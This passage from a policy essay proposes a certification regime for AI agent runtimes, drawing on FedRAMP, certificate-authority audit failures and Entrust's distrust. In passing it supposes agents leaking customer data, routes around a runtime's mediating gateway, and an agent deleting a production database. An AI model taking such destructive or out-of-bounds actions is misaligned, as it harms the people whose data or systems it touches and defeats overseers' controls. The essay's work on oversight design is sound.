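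FedRAMP encouraged assessors to share in confidence any criticism they were unwilling to put in an official report. This revealed problems that the government might otherwise have missed, but the need for a private channel suggests that FedRAMP thought payment affected what assessors wrote.

Random assignment from a common fund, as in the Gujarat trial, would remove most of that pressure. Suppose 50 runtime vendors each need one full adversarial examination and three shorter ones a year, which together cost the $280,000 estimated earlier. The fund would need $14 million a year, and repeating a fifth of the work would add $2.8 million. If the vendors had combined annual sales of $2.8 billion (an invented figure), a 0.6% levy on sales would cover both. A vendor with $1 million in sales would pay $6,000, and one with $500 million would pay $3 million. The larger vendor would object, with some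 reason, that it was paying for its competitors' certificates.

Vendors would also worry about drawing a laboratory that didn't understand their product or worked closely with a rival. The draw should include only laboratories qualified for that kind of runtime, and the one drawn should keep the product for perhaps two years so that a new laboratory doesn't have to start over every quarter.

A government laboratory would need about 31 full-time examiners to run the same programme, which takes 28 person-weeks per vendor, or 1,400 a year for all 50. FedRAMP, by comparison, has roughly two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million. Government examiners may also come under pressure from colleagues who want the product. The Justice Department's chief information officer pressed FedRAMP to approve GCC High, which the department had already adopted.

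Insurers have the longest record of certification, which Anderson and Fuloria trace back to the steam-boiler explosions of the nineteenth century. In 1894 William Merrill founded Underwriters' Laboratories, which tested fire doors and extinguishers for the insurance industry. Insurers have a reason to be strict because they pay for failures, but that doesn't guarantee good tests. One of the lock standards that overlooked bumping came from Underwriters' Laboratories.

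Runtimes are also harder to insure than boilers, because a single flaw in a popular runtime could expose thousands of customers on the same day, whereas boilers generally burst one at a time. Until insurers have claims data, they will probably exclude the largest losses or charge a great deal to cover them.

The best approach for now is probably to assign laboratories at random and have a small public office repeat a fifth of their work and control the list of approved laboratories. The office would need only about six examiners for the repeats, which should concentrate on tests with a definite answer.

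### What auditors missed at certificate authorities

When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks a digital certificate confirming that the site controls that address. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates. If an authority gives a criminal a certificate for the bank's address, the criminal can impersonate the bank. Browser makers therefore require the authorities to undergo regular audits, which the authorities pay for.

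These audits missed serious faults at WoSign, a Chinese authority. In 2015 an applicant who controlled one address could add any other address to the order before submitting it, and one person obtained a certificate for github.com this way. Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues* reports 33 wrongly issued certificates from this flaw and a related one. WoSign's next audit found neither flaw, and WoSign said they were too technical for most auditors to find.

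WoSign's audit reports did mention other faults, including 392 certificates with duplicate serial numbers, but WoSign had itself disclosed some of those faults to the auditors. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered it the authority's job to disclose problems, not the auditor's job to discover them. An audit on those terms gives little protection against an authority that hides its mistakes or hasn't noticed them.

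Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that record certificates as authorities issue them, provided evidence that didn't depend on the auditors. A log returns a signed timestamp, which the authority can include in the certificate. Browsers had begun to block certificates that used SHA-1, an outdated algorithm, if they were issued after 1 January 2016. WoSign kept issuing them with dates in December 2015, but three contained log timestamps from January, which proved that WoSign had backdated them. Mozilla thought WoSign had probably backdated 67 in total.

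The logs also revealed that Symantec, then a major authority, had wrongly issued certificates. In 2015 Symantec admitted issuing 23 test certificates without the knowledge of the organisations whose addresses they covered. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google found several more questionable certificates with only the logs "and a few minutes of work". According to Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*, Symantec had been wrongly issuing test certificates since 2009.

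In 2017 Google's Chrome team reported that another set of Symantec certificates, first estimated at 127, had grown to at least 30,000. Symantec replied that the 127 dated from before or after the periods its auditors had examined, so they couldn't have detected them. That may excuse the auditors, but it is a good argument for a log that anyone can check at any time. Under Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), Chrome reduced and eventually removed its trust in Symantec's system.

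Public logs have limits too, because an entry shows that a certificate exists but not how the authority checked the applicant. So the GitHub flaw was found by an applicant using WoSign's service, not from the logs. Mozilla (2025) also found that several audit reports still left out certificates they should have covered.

### What made withdrawal credible

In June 2024, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, one of the oldest certificate authorities. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites public incident reports showing six years of compliance failures and unmet promises to improve. *Entrust in Trouble* (Ristić, 2024) also describes persistent problems going back to 2020. In *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (2024), Wilkinson replied for Entrust that the company was disappointed but understood what had led to the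 decision.

Google could carry out this threat because Chrome enforces the decision automatically. A visitor to a site with a new Entrust certificate would see a full-page warning, even if they knew nothing about Entrust. Chrome had about 65% of the browser market, according to *Entrust situation*, a presentation by DigiCert, a competing certificate authority. Few websites would be willing to show that warning to most of their visitors.

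The decision also did little damage to Entrust's existing customers. Certificates issued before the November 2024 cut-off kept working until they expired, and website owners could buy replacements from many other authorities. Chrome applied the cut-off using the log timestamps, which Entrust couldn't backdate by itself. Companies that used Entrust certificates on their internal networks could override the block.

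FedRAMP was in a much weaker position with GCC High. Its reviewers spent 480 hours and held 18 technical sessions trying to establish how Microsoft encrypted data as it moved between servers, and FedRAMP ended the review in October 2023. It restarted the review the next year, and the new team reported "a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP still approved the product, with conditions, on 26 December 2024, largely because agencies had come to depend on it after being allowed to deploy it during the review.

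No buyer of agent runtimes seems to have Google's kind of power yet. The US government is a large customer, but GCC High shows how a product can become too widespread for the government to refuse. A very large company can have some effect on its own. Anderson and Fuloria report that Shell agreed to push for one private certificate, Achilles, in its purchasing requirements for industrial control systems. That would affect only Shell's own suppliers, though.

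AI companies are closer to the position of browser makers because a runtime has to send every request to a model. A company could refuse to serve runtimes that had lost their certificates. But some of these companies sell runtimes themselves, so rivals would suspect their motives, and customers could switch to models they run on their own computers.

The outside services that agents use may be better placed to enforce certification. A mail or payment service could ask for a runtime's configuration attestation before accepting an agent's request, and reject runtimes whose certificates the regime had withdrawn. These services suffer some of the harm when an agent misbehaves. The first service to require attestation would lose customers to the others, so several large services would probably have to start together.

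### What the regime should publish

The public record should name the laboratory and contain its full report, apart from details of flaws that the vendor hasn't fixed. Murdoch and colleagues describe banks that asked courts to rely on certification but often didn't disclose the reports, so customers' experts couldn't check them for limitations. Someone whose details leaked in the sales task could face the same obstacle when suing the company that ran the agent.

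FedRAMP has some rules worth copying. Its *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026) tell providers to publish the name of their current assessor. FedRAMP guidance also requires the assessor's summary to cover what failed and what remained in dispute, and the assessor must check that the provider hasn't changed the summary's meaning.

Failed attempts should be public too, or a vendor could drop out quietly and try again with a better-prepared version. Announcing every application at the start would prevent that, but it would also give vendors free publicity. ProPublica reports that being listed as "in process" on FedRAMP's website was a boon for GCC High. Instead, the laboratory could record a sealed entry in a public log on the first day, using a cryptographic hash that reveals nothing about the vendor. The regime would open the entry when the examination ended, or after a year if the vendor abandoned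 it.

A log of certificates alone wouldn't expose a careless laboratory. Google could recognise a false certificate for google.com immediately because it knew it hadn't requested one, but nobody can tell from a runtime certificate alone whether it was deserved. The log should therefore include the hash of each release and its results on the public tests. Anyone could then download the same release, rerun the tests and report any difference.

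Vendors would also have to report incidents. After the GitHub flaw, WoSign revoked the GitHub certificates but didn't search for others, and a certificate for a university's address was still valid almost a year later. A runtime vendor's report should therefore state which releases have the fault and how the vendor looked for other cases. A first notice within three days and a full public report within thirty seem reasonable, though both limits are guesses.

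These duties are useless if nobody at the vendor reads the regime's messages. After warnings about Cisco equipment failed to reach many cloud providers, FedRAMP began testing their contact addresses every quarter. FedRAMP (2026) reported in July that 652 services had answered and 10 had not. It named the ten publicly and gave them until 4 August to submit a plan or lose their certification. A runtime regime could easily copy this test, which would quickly identify vendors that had stopped looking after their products.

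### Suspending a certificate or a laboratory

The consequences should depend on how the vendor or laboratory behaved, as well as on the flaw:

| What happened | What the regime should do |
|---|---|
| Someone confirms a route around the gateway | Suspend that line of the certificate until a corrected release passes |
| The vendor misses a reporting deadline | Demand a plan, then suspend the certificate if the vendor doesn't carry it out |
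| The vendor hides a flaw or falsifies results | Revoke the whole certificate |
| A repeat test contradicts the laboratory's result | Require an explanation and repeat the laboratory's similar tests |
| The laboratory reports tests it didn't run, or keeps making serious errors | Stop giving it work and have other laboratories redo its current examinations |

A vendor that promptly reports its own flaw should lose only the affected line, and only until it fixes the flaw. Otherwise vendors will have a reason to keep quiet about flaws. Google's case against Entrust similarly rested on a long pattern of failures and broken promises.

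When a flaw isn't urgent, the regime could stop new installations first and give existing customers a deadline for switching to another runtime. Replacing a runtime takes longer than replacing a website certificate because the customer has to reconnect its tools and rewrite its policies. If agents are already leaking data through the flaw, customers should turn off the affected function at once, even if that interrupts their work.

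FedRAMP usually gives providers time to correct a failing. Its draft incident rules, as described in Mondaq's *FedRAMP Solicits Public Comment on Overhaul to Incident Communications Procedures*, would give a provider without proper procedures three months to fix the problem. Three months is reasonable for missing procedures, but much too long to leave open a route around the gateway.

The Common Criteria's critics couldn't find a precedent in their own field for penalizing a laboratory, but the web has one. Mozilla stopped accepting audits from Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office after the WoSign investigation, as wthayer recorded in *Ernst & Young Hong Kong*, an entry in Mozilla's public tracker. The ban covered only that office, which probably made it easier to impose.

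FedRAMP (2026) now has written rules for removing assessors. An assessor may not examine a service within two years of advising on it. AIUC would break this rule by helping applicants close gaps before it tests them. An assessor that loses its recognition twice can never regain it. FedRAMP had already required Kratos to produce a corrective plan for its work on GCC High, which could eventually have led to the firm losing its accreditation. Kratos disagreed with the decision but gave some of its assessors more training.

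Short-lived certificates would make it easier to suspend a laboratory. When a Common Criteria laboratory loses its licence, buyers may doubt every certificate it supported over the previous five years. Under a regime that tests every release, another laboratory would replace most of the old results within weeks, although the adversarial examinations would take longer.

### FedRAMP 20x so far

FedRAMP 20x is the closest current test of these ideas at government scale. Under FedRAMP's older process, providers describe their security in long documents that assessors check once a year. Under 20x, announced in March 2025, providers must meet a list of Key Security Indicators, and their own software checks these continuously and produces machine-readable results. Assessors examine both the service and the checking software.

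Demand was strong from the start. According to FedRAMP (2025), its first pilot had 26 providers, more than the number of services its former approval board processed in its last four years. But the *20x Phase 1 Recap* says FedRAMP finished reviewing only 13 of the 26 during that phase. The second pilot, which had stricter requirements, attracted 14 qualifying submissions and produced its first approvals in March 2026.

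In June, FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) opened 20x to cloud providers generally. The new rules have four classes: Class A is for providers working towards a higher class, and B, C and D replace the old low, moderate and high levels (Davis Wright Tremaine, *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026*, 2026). By 3 November, seven products had full Class A certification and the AI company Perplexity had the first full Class C (Will, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, 2026). No product had reached Class B or D under the full rules. Nearly 100 more products were in the process, and others, including ChatGPT, still had pilot certificates.

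FedRAMP 20x took about 17 months from its announcement to its first full certificate. That is slow for a programme designed to save time, though writing the rules took up much of the period. FedRAMP's older route has also become faster. GSA, the agency that houses FedRAMP, counted a record 114 approvals in fiscal year 2025 by July, more than double the previous year's total (GSA, 2025). At most four of those came through 20x, so continuous evidence can't explain most of the increase.

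All these figures measure speed and participation. Nobody has yet shown that services certified under 20x suffer fewer breaches. Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change* notes that providers are largely expected to define and justify their own security methods. This is a serious weakness if the aim is to compare products, because a provider can choose checks it already passes. FedRAMP (2026) admits that assessors in the second pilot were unsure how deeply to test.

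FedRAMP's small staff makes this more worrying. Former workers told ProPublica that the programme had become little more than a rubber stamp. GSA disputes this and points to stronger oversight, but it also says that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough". The agencies have to make that judgement, and they often lack the staff to do it.

A runtime regime should copy the format of 20x but set the tests itself, because the features that sped up reviews in the second pilot don't require vendors to choose what to check. Reviews went faster when submissions used a consistent structure, defined in advance what counted as a failure, and included an assessor's review of the checking code.

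### Where other approaches are stronger

Some critics would rather rely on liability and insurance. This works best when the loss is large, obvious and easy to trace. If an agent deletes a company's production database, the company can calculate the damage and sue, so the vendor has a reason to prevent another deletion even if no one writes a test for it. Liability works badly for people whose details leak from a customer database. They may never learn which runtime was responsible, and each may have lost too little to justify a lawsuit. A small vendor may also be unable to pay damages.

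Lawmakers can also put the liability in the wrong place. Anderson and Fuloria describe certified electronic signature devices in Europe that hardly anybody bought. The law presumed that signatures from these devices were valid, so a buyer accepted unlimited liability for whatever the device appeared to have signed. If certifying a runtime similarly made customers liable for everything in its log, they would be wise to avoid certified runtimes.

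Certifying the vendor's development process is a better way to assess upkeep than testing a single release. A test can't establish whether the vendor will fix next month's flaw quickly, but an examiner can check how the vendor handles reports, tests patches and helps customers install them. From 7 December 2026, FedRAMP requires all its certified cloud services to follow new rules for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. After 7 March 2027, it will revoke the certification of any that still don't. But process checks, like the audits behind STAR for AI, are weak evidence about any particular vulnerability. Anderson and Fuloria complain that certifiers too often ask whether developers ticked the right boxes.

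A structured assurance case may be best for an unusual or especially dangerous deployment. The operator states a claim, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. For example, a hospital might claim that an agent can't change a prescription without a doctor's approval. It would have to show that every route to the prescription system passes through the approval step, that the agent can't forge an approval, and that doctors read the requests carefully even on a busy night. The last claim depends on the hospital's staffing, so a laboratory couldn't settle it by testing the runtime.

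Writing and reviewing such a case takes expert time, and two cases are hard to compare, so this approach would be a poor way to choose among ten ordinary runtimes. The operator also wants its case to succeed, so someone independent should check it for missing claims.

The argument for waiting is that a bad standard is hard to remove. Anderson and Fuloria warn that an entrenched scheme can keep imposing costs even when people widely consider it a failure. This argument is persuasive for measures of drift from the user's request and for rules about agents that work together, because designs are changing and nobody has agreed on what a good result looks like. It is much less persuasive for complete mediation, which the 1972 panel had already defined. Waiting also lets products spread, and GCC High shows that a regulator may then find them very hard to reject.

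### How open-source runtimes could take part

An open-source project may have no sales, no legal department and nobody to sign a contract with a laboratory. It could still run the public tests in its own build system and publish the results with each release. It would owe nothing under a levy based on sales, and the common fund could pay for its adversarial examination if enough people used it. Large vendors would subsidise a free competitor, although many of them probably build on the same open-source components.

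The regime shouldn't require a sponsor. When FedRAMP 20x let providers apply without a federal agency sponsor, it attracted products that had struggled to get into the program before, including tools for managing compliance. A project would need at least two people who agreed to receive security reports and answer the regime's test messages. If they stopped answering, the certificate would lapse, even if the code was still good.

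Anyone can modify open-source software, so the certificate should identify one exact build by its hash. A company that changes the code would have to run the tests on its own version and take responsibility for the result. A company that ships the certified build unchanged could rely on the project's certificate for the code, but would still have to show that its settings match the certified ones.
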